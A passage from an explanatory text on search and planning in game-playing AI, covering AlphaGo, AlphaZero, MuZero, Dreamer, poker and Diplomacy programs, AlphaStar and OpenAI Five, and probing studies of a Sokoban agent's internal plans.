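The search explores B next, although A has the better average, because B has had fewer trials. If that trial gives a result of 0.40, B's average drops to 0.48 and its bonus shrinks. The scores become 0.81 for A, 0.79 for B and 0.72 for C, and the search returns to A. Before that trial, UCT with its constant set to 0.5 would have scored the three moves at 0.80, 0.92 and 0.93 and chosen C, which has both the lowest prior and the worst result.

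### AlphaGo's networks

AlphaGo needed a policy accurate enough to use as a prior and a way to judge positions more accurately than random play could. Silver and colleagues built four parts for it.

The main **policy network** learned to predict human moves from 30 million positions played on KGS, an online Go server. It predicted the human's move 57% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier program. Because it took 3 milliseconds per move, the team also trained a much cruder **rollout policy**, which matched the human move only 24.2% of the time but took 2 microseconds, fast enough to play out whole games.

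They then copied the policy network and improved the copy by self-play. The copy played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, and training made every move it had played in a game more likely if it won and less likely if it lost. The improved network beat the original in more than 80% of games. Without any search, it also won 85% of games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, which ran 100,000 simulations per move.

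The last part, the **value network**, estimated the winner from a position. It was first trained on human games, but successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share one result, so the network memorised whole games. Its error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. The team instead had the improved policy play 30 million games against itself and took a single position from each. The errors on training and new positions were then almost equal, at about 0.23. A single evaluation by the value network was nearly as accurate as averaging many rollouts played by the strong policy, and used about 15,000 times less computation.

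During play, AlphaGo used these in the four stages of MCTS. The policy network supplied the priors, and each new position's score was the average of the value network's estimate and the result of one fast rollout. The version that combined the estimate and the rollout won at least 95% of games against versions that used only one of them. The original policy network worked better for the priors than the stronger copy trained by self-play. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because human players spread their choices over several promising moves, while self-play training concentrates on one, and a search needs alternatives to compare.

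Running on a single machine, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. In October 2015, a version running on 176 graphics processors beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0. This was the first time a program had beaten a professional at full-sized Go without a handicap. AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions in that match than Deep Blue had in its chess match against Kasparov.

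### The match with Lee Sedol and move 37

In March 2016 an improved AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, and won 4–1. It ran on 48 tensor processing units (TPUs), chips that Google designed for neural networks.

AlphaGo's best-known move was its 37th in the second game, when it placed a stone next to one of Lee's on the fifth line from the edge. Professionals conventionally considered this too high because it gives the opponent secure territory between the stone and the edge. Commentators at first thought the move was a mistake. Lee took more than ten minutes to reply, and AlphaGo won the game. David Silver, who led the project, said afterwards that the policy network had estimated the chance of a human playing there at about one in 10,000.

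Under the PUCT rule, a search could still reach such a move. With a prior of 0.0001 and $c$ at 1.5, an untried move has a bonus of 0.0015 after 100 trials from that position and 0.15 after a million. The move therefore gets its first trials late, but if those go well, its average result outweighs the prior. Move 37 is decent evidence that lookahead decided the choice, because the policy trained on human games would almost never have played it.

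The same calculation can also hurt the program. In the fourth game, Lee's 78th move was one to which AlphaGo's policy had also given a probability of around one in 10,000. AlphaGo began playing badly soon afterwards and lost, most likely because its search had spent very few trials on that reply. Researchers who built earlier minimax programs had worried about this kind of omission.

### AlphaGo Zero: training the network to match the search

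AlphaGo's networks learned from people first and from the results of games second, and the search used them only once training was over. The next version put the search inside the training. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), describe AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play, used no human games and did no rollouts. It had one neural network with two outputs: move probabilities $p$ and an estimate $v$ of who would win. Training ran as a loop:

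1. **Play.** The current best network played games against itself, 25,000 in each round. Before every move it ran a search of 1,600 simulations, about 0.4 seconds' work, with $p$ as the priors and $v$ as the score of each new position.
2. **Record.** For each position the program saved the share of visits that each move had received, written $\pi$. When the game ended it added the winner, $z$, as +1 or −1 from the point of view of the player to move.
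3. **Train.** The network adjusted its weights so that $p$ moved towards $\pi$ and $v$ moved towards $z$.
4. **Compare.** The new network played 400 games against the best one so far. If it won more than 55%, it became the player that generated the next round.

For the first 30 moves of a game, the program chose each move at random, with probability proportional to its visit count. After that, it played the most visited move. It also mixed random noise into the priors at the current position, with a weight of one quarter, so that every move had some chance of being tried.

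The training step reduces a single number, the loss:

$$l = (z - v)^2 \;-\; \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a \;+\; c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is the error in predicting the winner. The second is smallest when the network's move probabilities equal the search's. The third discourages large weights $\theta$, which helps prevent the network from memorising its training data. The $c$ here is unrelated to the one in PUCT.

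Take the three moves from the table and suppose the search stopped after those 16 visits:

| Move | Network's prior | Training target |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 11/16 = 0.6875 |
| B | 0.30 | 4/16 = 0.25 |
| C | 0.20 | 1/16 = 0.0625 |

Training would raise the network's probability for A, lower it for B, and lower it much more for C. The second term of the loss would fall from 0.88 to 0.78 if the network's probabilities came to match the search's exactly. If the network had estimated $v$ at 0.2 and the player then won, the first term would be (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, and training would raise $v$.

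The network learns to predict immediately what the search needed 1,600 simulations to find. The next search starts from these better predictions and gets further in the same time, which gives the network a better training target. Samuel's checkers program gained a primitive form of this benefit by saving positions, but it could reuse only those it had already met, while a network generalises to new ones.

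A system that trains on its own judgements could end up with judgements that are consistent but wrong. Samuel prevented this by fixing the weight on piece advantage, and AlphaGo Zero did so by training on the actual winner of each game. Its search also applied the exact rules whenever a simulation reached the end of a game, so some of its scores were exact rather than estimated.

The loop also eases credit assignment. AlphaGo's self-play training had rewarded every move in a won game, including blunders, and relied on millions of games to average out the noise. Dwarkesh Patel, host of the Dwarkesh Podcast, contrasts this with MCTS, which he describes as suggesting a better action at every move, so the learner doesn't have to work out which of its moves won the game. The suggestion is usually, though not always, better, and it gives the learner a separate training signal for each of a game's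 200 or so positions instead of one for the whole game.

### How much of the strength was search?

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, which had trained for several months. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games it beat that version 100–0 under the conditions of the Seoul match, using 4 TPUs to its opponent's 48. A larger network then trained for 40 days on 29 million games. Silver and colleagues rated the programs on the Elo scale, on which a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games, and gave each of them five seconds a move:

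| Program | Learned from | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero's network, no search | Self-play | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo, version that beat Fan Hui | Human games, then self-play | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo, version that beat Lee Sedol | Human games, then self-play | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Human games, then self-play with search | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Self-play with search | 5,185 |

Without search, the program plays whichever move its network rates most probable, and its rating falls by 2,130 Elo points. By the Elo formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. That figure shouldn't be taken literally, but the gap is enormous. Still, the network alone played almost as well as the earlier program that beat a professional 5–0 while running its search on 176 graphics processors. Training had compressed much of the lookahead from earlier searches into a single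 pass through the network.

The table doesn't show that human games were harmful. AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online in January 2017, used the same learning method as Zero but started from human games and kept some hand-made features. It finished about 330 points behind Zero and lost a 100-game match to it 89–11. The gap between Zero and the Lee Sedol version was far larger, but much of it came from the network's design. In Silver and colleagues' tests on identical training data, a more modern architecture added over 600 points, and merging the policy and value networks into one added about 600 more.

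For comparison, DeepMind also trained a network with AlphaGo Zero's architecture to imitate human players. This network predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught one, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within the first day of training.

Three hours into training, AlphaGo Zero grabbed stones greedily, like a human beginner. By 19 hours it was playing with a sense of territory and of which groups could survive, and later it rediscovered standard corner sequences and came to prefer some that professionals hadn't known. Human beginners learn in their first lessons to read ladders, which are long chases, sometimes right across the board, in which each move forces the next. Zero understood them only much later in training. A plausible guess is that a person can follow a single forced line for 30 moves with little effort, while a search that divides 1,600 simulations among many branches rarely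 gets that deep until the network already knows which moves are forced.

### AlphaZero

In December 2017 DeepMind applied the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) called the new program AlphaZero in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. AlphaZero used the same settings for all three games, apart from scaling the exploration noise to the number of legal moves, and trained a separate network for each.

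AlphaZero simplified AlphaGo Zero's training loop by updating one network continually instead of testing each new version against the best one so far. It ran 800 simulations per move in training. AlphaGo Zero had exploited the fact that a Go board looks the same when rotated or reflected, but AlphaZero dropped this because pawns move only forwards. Since chess games are often drawn, AlphaZero's value output estimated the expected result, with a draw counting as 0, whereas AlphaGo Zero's had estimated the chance of winning.

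| Game | Training time | Self-play games | Opponent | Result over 100 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | 44 million | Stockfish 8 | 28 wins, 72 draws, 0 losses |
| Shogi | 12 hours | 24 million | Elmo | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses |
| Go | 34 hours | 21 million | AlphaGo Zero (3-day version) | 60 wins, 40 losses |

The training times were short because 5,000 TPUs generated the games and 64 newer ones trained the network. Google DeepMind's *AlphaZero and MuZero* gives 13 days for Go, the training time of the longer run in the final 2018 paper.

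Chess programmers objected to the match conditions. Stockfish had only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had already examined, and a fixed minute per move kept it from spending extra time on critical positions. DeepMind's full paper, published in *Science* in December 2018, reported a 1,000-game match at tournament time limits against a better-equipped Stockfish. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest.

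AlphaZero searched about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with about 70 million for Stockfish. Silver and colleagues credit the network with focusing the search on the right lines. They also suggest that MCTS suits neural networks because a network's scores contain occasional large errors. Minimax passes extreme scores up the tree, so a single badly overrated position can determine the move. MCTS averages over thousands of positions, which lets many such errors cancel.

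This is a plausible account of why AlphaZero worked, since earlier chess programs with MCTS had been much weaker than those with alpha-beta search. But minimax can also be combined with networks, as in Stockfish 16, which uses alpha-beta search with a small, fast network.

### Buying strength in training or at the board

AlphaZero can get stronger by training longer or by searching longer before each move. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how far one can replace the other in Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board and each tries to connect their own two sides. Hex has simple rules and can be played on a board of any size. On boards up to 9×9, an existing program, MoHex, plays perfectly, so Jones had a fixed standard to measure against.

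Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, saved 2,800 snapshots, and played them all against one another. Between random and perfect play, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points. A player with twice its opponent's compute won about two games in three. He notes that the odds are the same in a simple game where each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins. Each extra row and column multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven.

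Then he varied the search on the 9×9 board from 1 position to 512. For a given strength, each tenfold increase in training compute reduced the **test-time compute** needed, which is the computation spent on a single decision after training, by a factor of about 15. So if one network needs to search 225 positions per move, a network with 100 times the training compute should play as well by evaluating only the current position. Beyond that point, more training can't reduce the search any further.

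The trade-off between training and test-time compute surprised Jones, who had thought that the same improvement would take much less compute at test time. His explanation is that a search has to find a good move for one position, while training has to improve play over all the positions that might come up. Which approach uses less compute overall depends on how much the program will play, because training happens once and search is repeated at every move.

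Small-board Hex is much simpler than Go, and every network Jones trained could in principle reach perfect play, after which more compute would bring no gain. Other games show part of the same pattern. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that Neumann and Gros found similar gains from training compute in Connect Four and Pentago. Preliminary experiments in *AutoGo*, the code from Jang's 2026 rebuild, suggest that Go networks gain predictably from both training and test-time compute. Companies that build reasoning language models now face the same trade-off between the two.

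The cost of training these programs has fallen sharply. By 2020, KataGo, David Wu's open-source Go program, had cut the compute needed to train a very strong player from scratch by a factor of 40. In May 2026 Jang said that with AI coding tools, work that had taken a DeepMind research team and millions of dollars now takes a few thousand dollars of rented compute. He set out to beat KataGo with fewer of its special techniques, and told Dwarkesh Podcast that some had become unnecessary while others were still very useful. His best model wins 77% of its games against a recent KataGo release. He had Anthropic's Claude run the experiments, and says he was mainly interested in automating the researcher.

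### The four questions, asked of AlphaZero

AlphaZero uses the exact rules of the game in every simulation. Its programmers supplied code that computes the position after any move and detects when the game is over. Needing this code is the main limit on where AlphaZero can be applied, since few problems outside board games come with it. MuZero later replaced the rules inside the search with a learned model.

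AlphaZero's search scores unfinished positions with a learned value estimate and finished ones by the rules of the game. Before training, the network's weights are random, so it gives the 800 simulations per move almost no useful guidance, and early progress comes from the results of finished games.

The program plays the move that its search visited most, so the lookahead determines the choice by design. Without search, AlphaGo Zero was 2,130 Elo points weaker. In many positions, though, the search only confirms the network's first choice. AlphaZero also plans in both of the senses defined earlier. It searches during play, and it trained on the results of millions of earlier searches, so even the move its network prefers before searching reflects earlier planning.

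AlphaZero's programmers set its goal by scoring a win as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, so a certain draw is worth the same as an even gamble between winning and losing. AlphaGo maximised its chance of winning and ignored the margin. When it was ahead, it would give up points to make the win safer, which commentators sometimes mistook for weak play. Someone inferring its goal from its moves might have guessed that it was trying to take territory, but that guess would have been wrong in those positions. At each move, AlphaZero's search maximises its network's learned estimate of the result, which is reliable only for the kinds of position that self-play has produced.

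## Planning with a learned model, and winning without search, 2017–2022

AlphaZero's search relied on exact rules and a board fully visible to both players. Between 2017 and 2022, researchers took on games in which one or both were missing. An Atari program gets a picture and a score but no rules, while a poker program has the rules but can't see the opponent's cards. StarCraft II and Dota 2, two professionally played video games, hide much of the map and allow only a fraction of a second for each action.

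### MuZero

In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues at DeepMind replaced the rules inside AlphaZero's search with a neural network. Their program, MuZero, has three parts:

- The **representation function** $h$ turns recent observations, such as the last 32 frames of an Atari game, into an array of numbers called the hidden state.
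- The **dynamics function** $g$ takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state.
- The **prediction function** $f$ takes a hidden state and gives move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network did.

$$s^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t) \qquad r^k, s^k = g(s^{k-1}, a^k) \qquad p^k, v^k = f(s^k)$$

Suppose the search is examining "left, then fire". It runs $h$ once on the real screen, applies $g$ with "left" and then with "fire", and applies $f$ to the result. If the predicted rewards are 0 and 1, the final value is 4, and the discount is 0.997, this line of play is worth 0 + 0.997 × 1 + 0.994 × 4, or about 4.97. The search backs that number up the tree as usual and never produces a picture of the game. MuZero ran 800 of these simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari games.

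To train the network, MuZero takes a stored position and runs $g$ forward five steps, using the actions it took in the game. At each step it compares the predicted reward with the real one and the predicted move probabilities with the search's visit counts. It compares the predicted value with the game's result or, in Atari games, with the next ten rewards plus the search's estimate of what follows. The hidden state has no target, so it doesn't have to resemble the screen.

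Earlier learned models mostly tried to predict the screen image. Schrittwieser and colleagues argue that planning pixel by pixel takes too much computation, and that a model that reconstructs the screen spends most of its capacity on details that may not matter. For example, a bullet a few pixels wide can end the game, so it can matter more than an explosion that fills half the screen but doesn't affect the next move. Training on reward, policy and value pushes the network to track the bullet and lets it ignore the explosion. The aim is **value equivalence**, meaning that a sequence of actions earns the same total reward in the model as in the real game.

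MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go, with a smaller network. On the 57 Atari games, its median score was 2,041%, on a scale where random play is 0% and a human tester is 100%. The best earlier agent, R2D2, had a median of 1,921% and learned without a model. MuZero beat R2D2 on 42 games but scored 0 on Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are too sparse for its model to learn much.

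Longer searches helped far more in Go than in Atari games. In Go, MuZero matched AlphaZero, which searched with the real rules, even at ten seconds a move, about 100 times as long as the searches in training. In Atari games the gains were small and stopped at around 100 simulations, and the policy played well without search. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the Atari model was less accurate and that the policy had already learned most of what search could add.

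Search still mattered during Atari training. On Ms. Pac-Man, MuZero's network learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score when trained by Q-learning, the method behind DQN, than when trained with search. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists later work that MuZero influenced, including methods for environments with chance events and for learning from recorded data. Google DeepMind uses MuZero to compress YouTube videos.

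### Dreamer

In *Dream to Control* (2019), Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues used a learned model differently. Their agent, Dreamer, practises inside the model and doesn't search when it acts. Training repeats three steps:

1. **Learn the model.** From stored experience, Dreamer learns to compress images into compact states, predict the next state, and predict the reward.
2. **Practise in imagination.** Starting from states it has really visited, it plays out 15 steps inside the model. A value function estimates the reward beyond those steps.
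3. **Act.** It uses the improved policy in the real environment and stores what happens.

In the second step, neural networks compute every part of the imagined sequence, so the training program can calculate how a small change in an action would change the predicted return. It then adjusts the policy to raise that return. This is background planning, and it suits tasks such as moving a simulated robot's joints, where actions are continuous and searching a tree of separate moves is awkward.

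Hafner and colleagues tested Dreamer on 20 control tasks, using only camera images. It averaged 823 points after 5 million steps. PlaNet, which learned the same kind of model but planned before every action, averaged 332. The best model-free agent reached 786 after 100 million steps. PlaNet also lacked a value function and ignored everything beyond its planning horizon, so Dreamer's higher score doesn't show that practising in advance beats planning before each action. When Hafner and colleagues trained a policy without a value function, it was short-sighted too.

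Dreamer learned best when its model had to reconstruct the image, and predicting rewards alone wasn't enough. MuZero didn't reconstruct images, but it learned from values and search results as well as rewards, and it had 20 billion frames of Atari play. With less experience or rarer rewards, reconstructing the image gives the model more to learn from.

### How much planning at the moment of choice adds

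MuZero used search to choose its actions in training, to produce its training targets and to act once training was over. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, separated these uses on eight tasks, including two Atari games, a small Pac-Man, Sokoban, 9×9 Go and simulated robots. They set random play at 0% and the full MuZero at 100%:

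| Where the agent used tree search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (one step of lookahead for training targets) | 46.7% |
| To choose actions during training | 66.7% |
| To produce training targets | 68.5% |
| For both during training | 90.3% |
| For both during training, and when tested | 100% |

Search during training accounts for about four fifths of the improvement from the first row to the last. Search at decision time was crucial on only two tasks, Go and Acrobot, in which a two-jointed pendulum has to swing itself upright. Learning often didn't require deep search, and agents that looked only two steps ahead in training still learned reasonable policies, even in Sokoban and Go.

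More search could also hurt performance. When the agents ran 625 simulations per move, far more than in training, their median score was 4.7 points below normal, possibly because small errors in the model added up. Scores collapsed when a search that tried every action in turn replaced MCTS, even with a perfect simulator. The value function had learned from positions reached by reasonable play, so it was inaccurate for positions that followed strange moves.

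Hamrick and colleagues also tested whether planning helps in unfamiliar situations. They trained Pac-Man agents on up to 100 mazes, then moved them to a different kind of maze. Searching with a perfect simulator helped somewhat, but the agents still performed much worse than they would have if trained directly on the new mazes.

These medians depend on the choice of tasks. Hamrick and colleagues suspect that many popular test environments, perhaps even Sokoban, don't require much lookahead. On the full-sized Go board, AlphaGo Zero was rated more than 2,000 Elo points lower without search.

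### Poker: searching with hidden cards

*DeepStack*, which describes an expert-level poker program, points out that the search methods behind earlier successes such as chess and Go relied on both players having the same information. A chess program can ignore how a position arose and which moves the opponent turned down. In *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2017), Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University use a small game to show why a poker program can't ignore these things. A coin lands heads or tails, and only player 1 sees it. Player 1 can sell the coin, which earns 50 cents on average if it is heads and loses 50 cents if it is tails, or play on and have player 2 guess how it landed. Player 1 loses a dollar if the guess is right and wins a dollar if it is wrong.

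If player 2 always guesses heads, player 1 sells when the coin lands heads, plays on when it lands tails, and averages 75 cents. If player 2 always guesses tails, player 1 does the reverse and averages 25 cents. Player 2 does best by guessing heads a quarter of the time. Playing on then earns player 1 as much as selling, whichever way the coin landed, and player 1 averages zero. If the selling prices were swapped, player 2 should guess heads three quarters of the time. The right guess therefore depends on the value of selling even after player 1 has decided not to sell, and a search that starts from the current situation leaves that value out.

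Stopping the search early causes another problem. When good players play rock-paper-scissors, each move is worth zero on average. A search that stopped right after player 1's hidden choice would score all three moves equally, and might play rock every time. Brown, Sandholm and Amos address this in *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* by letting the opponent choose among several strategies for the rest of the game at the point where the search stops. An agent that always played rock would then face an opponent who played paper.

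Brown and Sandholm's program Libratus played two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, which has about 10^161 decision points. Before the match, it computed a **blueprint**, a strategy for a simplified version of the game that, for example, allowed fewer bet sizes. During a hand, it worked out a more detailed strategy for the situation it had reached, and repeated this as the hand went on or when the opponent made a bet that the blueprint didn't cover.

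Search can be exploited if it assumes that the opponent has followed the blueprint. Suppose the blueprint in the coin game has player 1 play on with three quarters of heads and half of tails. When player 1 plays on, the coin is then heads 60% of the time, so search leads player 2 to always guess heads, and player 1 can profit by playing on only with tails. Libratus used "safe" methods, which require that the new strategy give the opponent no more than the blueprint would have, whatever the opponent holds.

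In January 2017 Libratus beat top professionals over 120,000 hands. Its successor, Pluribus, beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019, as Brown and Sandholm report in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*. It looked only a few moves ahead, and at the limit of its search each player could choose among four strategies for the rest of the hand: the blueprint, and versions of it that leaned towards folding, calling or raising. Search of this kind made strong poker programs much cheaper:

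| | Libratus | Pluribus |
|---|---|---|
| Players at the table | 2 | 6 |
| Test | 120,000 hands | 10,000 hands |
| Computation before play | 3 million core-hours, about $100,000 | Under $150 |
| Hardware during play | 1,200 processor cores | 28 processor cores |

Brown has since estimated that letting the poker program think for about 20 seconds improved it as much as making its model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. This must be an extrapolation, since nobody could build a model that large. Search also replaced training at a far better rate than in Jones's Hex experiments, where searching 225 positions per move was worth about 100 times more training. Part of the reason may be that the poker search not only looked further ahead but also replaced a coarse version of the game with a finer one where the blueprint was weakest.

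### Cicero: a planner that talks

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then all move at once. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, some self-play methods converge, with enough computation, on a strategy that nobody can beat on average. Diplomacy also rewards cooperation, and there self-play may settle on conventions that human allies don't share. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, describe how Meta's Cicero (2022) dealt with this by combining a planner with a language model:

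1. **Predict.** The planner predicts what every player will do, from the board and the conversations so far. It weighs how good each move is and how likely a human would be to make it.
2. **Plan.** It picks the best move for Cicero given those predictions, and a move for the other player that is both plausible and good for Cicero. Together these are the "intent".
3. **Write.** A language model with 2.7 billion parameters, further trained on human Diplomacy conversations, writes a message that fits the intent. If the plan is to enter Bulgaria with Austria's help, the message asks Austria for support.
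4. **Filter.** Other components reject messages that are nonsensical, that contradict the plan, or that would give too much away.

Cicero replanned whenever it sent or received a message, and at the end of each turn it played its latest plan. The planner's policy and value functions were trained through self-play, with a penalty for straying too far from human behaviour.

Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league in 2022, scored more than twice the human average, and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. Experts also rated sample messages from 126 situations and found that 93% of Cicero's fitted the planned moves, compared with 76% of a plain language model's. Conversation affected the plan by changing the predictions, but the planner chose the moves, so Cicero's success is little evidence that a language model could plan by itself.

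### AlphaStar and OpenAI Five

In StarCraft II, two players build economies and armies and control hundreds of units. DeepMind's AlphaStar had about 10^26 possible actions at each step. In Dota 2, two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. OpenAI Five took about 20,000 actions per game, compared with 150 moves in Go. Neither program used tree search. At each step, a network with a memory of the game so far received the latest observation and output an action.

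| | AlphaStar | OpenAI Five |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Imitation of human games | Self-play |
| Training | 12 agents with 32 TPUs each, for 44 days | One agent, for 180 days over ten months |
| Main result | Ranked above 99.8% of human players | Beat the world champions 2–0 |

Plain self-play in StarCraft can cycle through strategies without making progress, because strategy A may beat B, B may beat C, and C may beat A. To address this, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues trained AlphaStar in a "league", described in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. The main agents played against one another and against past versions, while "exploiter" agents trained to find the main agents' weaknesses. The league produced almost 900 players. On the official game server, under limits on how fast it could act, AlphaStar reached the top human tier with all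 three of the game's races.

AlphaStar depended heavily on human play. Imitation alone put it above 84% of human players. In a smaller experiment, a version trained without human data rated 149 Elo, below the game's built-in "very easy" opponent, which rated 418, while the full method reached 1,540. Random exploration is very unlikely to find the thousands of actions needed to build an air force and use it well. AlphaStar played anonymously, so its ranking doesn't show how it would do against people who could study it over many games.

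OpenAI Five didn't imitate human games. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report that they added small rewards for things like collecting resources, based on their own knowledge of the game, and that these were important for learning. They also measured how far ahead the training counted rewards. If each step lasts $T$ seconds, the horizon is

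$$H = \frac{T}{1-\gamma}$$

With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9993 and steps of 0.133 seconds, the horizon is about three minutes. Extending it to between six and twelve minutes made a trained agent stronger, so the agent could evidently learn from consequences thousands of steps later.

OpenAI Five played a restricted game, with 17 of the 117 heroes and some items removed, and hand-written scripts chose its purchases. After beating the champions in April 2019, it played 7,257 public games and won 99.4% of them, or about 99% excluding the 3,140 games that opponents abandoned. Twenty-nine teams beat it, winning 42 games in total.

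Neither system had an explicit plan that a researcher could read. AlphaStar came closest, because in some of its training games it earned reward for following a strategy, such as a build order, taken from a human game. In *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019), Raiman, Zhang and Wolski trained small networks on the agent's memory, and these could often predict which buildings the team would attack 30 to 90 seconds later. The memory therefore contained information about the team's future actions, but this does not show that the agent had compared alternatives or that the information caused the attacks.

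### When search seemed to pay, by 2022

Most of this evidence suggested that search at decision time helps when the program has an accurate model and enough time to use it, and when one wrong move can decide the game. Schrittwieser and colleagues concluded that models help most in "precision planning domains" such as Go. Hamrick and colleagues thought skipping search at test time might be sensible in many standard environments. For games like Dota 2, Berner and colleagues relied on scale, and expected their methods to work on any contest between two teams that computers could simulate a very large number of times.

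Others thought the real-time programs were weaker because they did not search. *Reasoning is not search*, a later forum post, contrasts AlphaGo and AlphaZero, which became clearly superhuman, with AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, which in its author's view did not. This suggests that search helped, but StarCraft and Dota also differ from Go in their hidden information, speed and number of possible actions, so the lack of search may not be the cause. OpenAI Five did beat the world champions, though in a restricted version of Dota.

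Brown thought the lesson from poker applied well beyond games. In an interview with Imbue (2023), he said that researchers were putting great effort into training larger language models, while the computation those models used for each answer stayed fixed.

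## What game agents learned inside: lookahead and goals, 2016–2025

AlphaStar and OpenAI Five used no search, but their networks may still have learned to look ahead internally. Researchers have tested this most closely on two smaller systems, an agent that plays Sokoban and the network inside a chess engine. Over the same years, other researchers found skilled game agents pursuing outcomes that their designers hadn't intended.

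### A Sokoban agent that plays better after a pause

In Sokoban, the player walks around a small walled grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make the level unsolvable. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained an agent on this game without giving it the rules, a model or a search procedure. Its network has three layers with a memory, and it runs all three layers three times, or for three "ticks", before each move. The memory has the same grid layout as the board and carries over from move to move, so the network can continue computation it began on earlier moves.

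After a billion training steps, the agent solved 99% of levels it hadn't seen. An agent with an explicit learned model solved 84%, and a network whose structure copied a planning algorithm solved 56%.

Guez and colleagues looked for three signs of planning in the agent's behaviour. The first was coping with new situations. The agent trained on levels with four boxes and did only 3.5% worse on levels with seven. The second was learning from little data. With 10,000 training levels, the agent's success rate was 6.5 points lower on new levels than on familiar ones, compared with 33.5 points for a smaller version of the network. The third was benefiting from extra time. When they made the agent stand still for a few steps at the start of a level, it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels.

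The gain from extra time is the strongest evidence of these, because the board doesn't change during the pause. An agent that only reacted to what it saw would gain nothing from seeing the same board again. On the hardest levels, a tree search guided by a small network still did better, solving 94% in 10 hours, while a deeper version of the agent's network solved 80% in under 48 minutes.

Behaviour like this could still have another cause, such as the memory needing a few steps to settle. Researchers had to look inside the network to rule that out.

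### Reading the plan and changing it

Bush and colleagues trained two kinds of probe on the agent's memory. For each square, one probe predicted which way, if any, the agent would next push a box off it. The other predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it. The probes were too small to solve Sokoban by themselves, and similar probes given only the board did far worse. Drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The predictions also became more accurate during a pause.

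As with the probes on OpenAI Five's memory, this may be only a correlation, because a probe can predict behaviour from activity that doesn't cause it. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found a clear case of this in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. Their probe predicted the agent's own steps fairly well, scoring 72 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. But when they edited the network's activity to change what the probe read, the agent's action changed to match in only 7% of cases.

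A better test is to edit the decoded plan and see whether the agent follows the new one. Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short or a long route. They added the probe's pattern for "never step here" to squares on the short route, and its pattern for the right direction at the start of the long one. The agent then took the long route and solved the level 90% to 99% of the time, depending on which layer they edited. Random patterns of similar strength worked about 30% of the time. In another 200 levels, they tried to redirect a box instead and succeeded 56% to 81% of the time, compared with 4% to 32% for random patterns.

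Those levels were simple and handmade, but Taufeeque and colleagues ran a similar test on a standard set of hard ones. Editing the planned direction of a box changed the push as intended in 49% of cases. The failures often came when the new direction would have left the box stuck. The success rate rose to 82.5% when they counted an edit as successful if any of the three alternative directions worked. If they stopped editing partway through a bad plan, the agent usually formed a better one and followed it. This looks like the agent evaluating its plans, though they also suggest that the network may have malfunctioned because its activity for other squares still reflected the old plan.

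The agent often starts a level by walking in a small circle without touching a box, even though it loses 0.1 points of reward with each step. The decoded plan was worse than usual when a circle began and improved about 60% faster per step during it. When the team made the agent stand still for six steps first, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared. Training had probably taught the agent to walk in circles to gain computing time. The extra time matters because, in levels the agent solved only after a pause, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early when it had no pause.

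### How the network builds a route

In a follow-up, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues read the plan without probes. The agent's memory consists of 96 grids, called channels, each with one number for every square of the board. The team inspected all 96 and found 59 that held parts of a route. In a "box goes right" channel, a high number on a square means the agent will push a box right if one reaches that square. When the team erased what these 59 channels had stored from earlier moves, the agent's solve rate fell by 58%. Erasing the other 37 lowered it by 11%, and erasing 37 chosen at random from the 59 lowered it by 41%.

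The connections between these channels build the plan in four stages, which overlap:

1. **Start.** High numbers appear next to the boxes and the targets.
2. **Extend.** At each tick, the connections copy these numbers to neighbouring squares, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. They favour straight lines over turns.
3. **Prune.** Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. These spread back along a blocked route and erase it, so that another can replace it.
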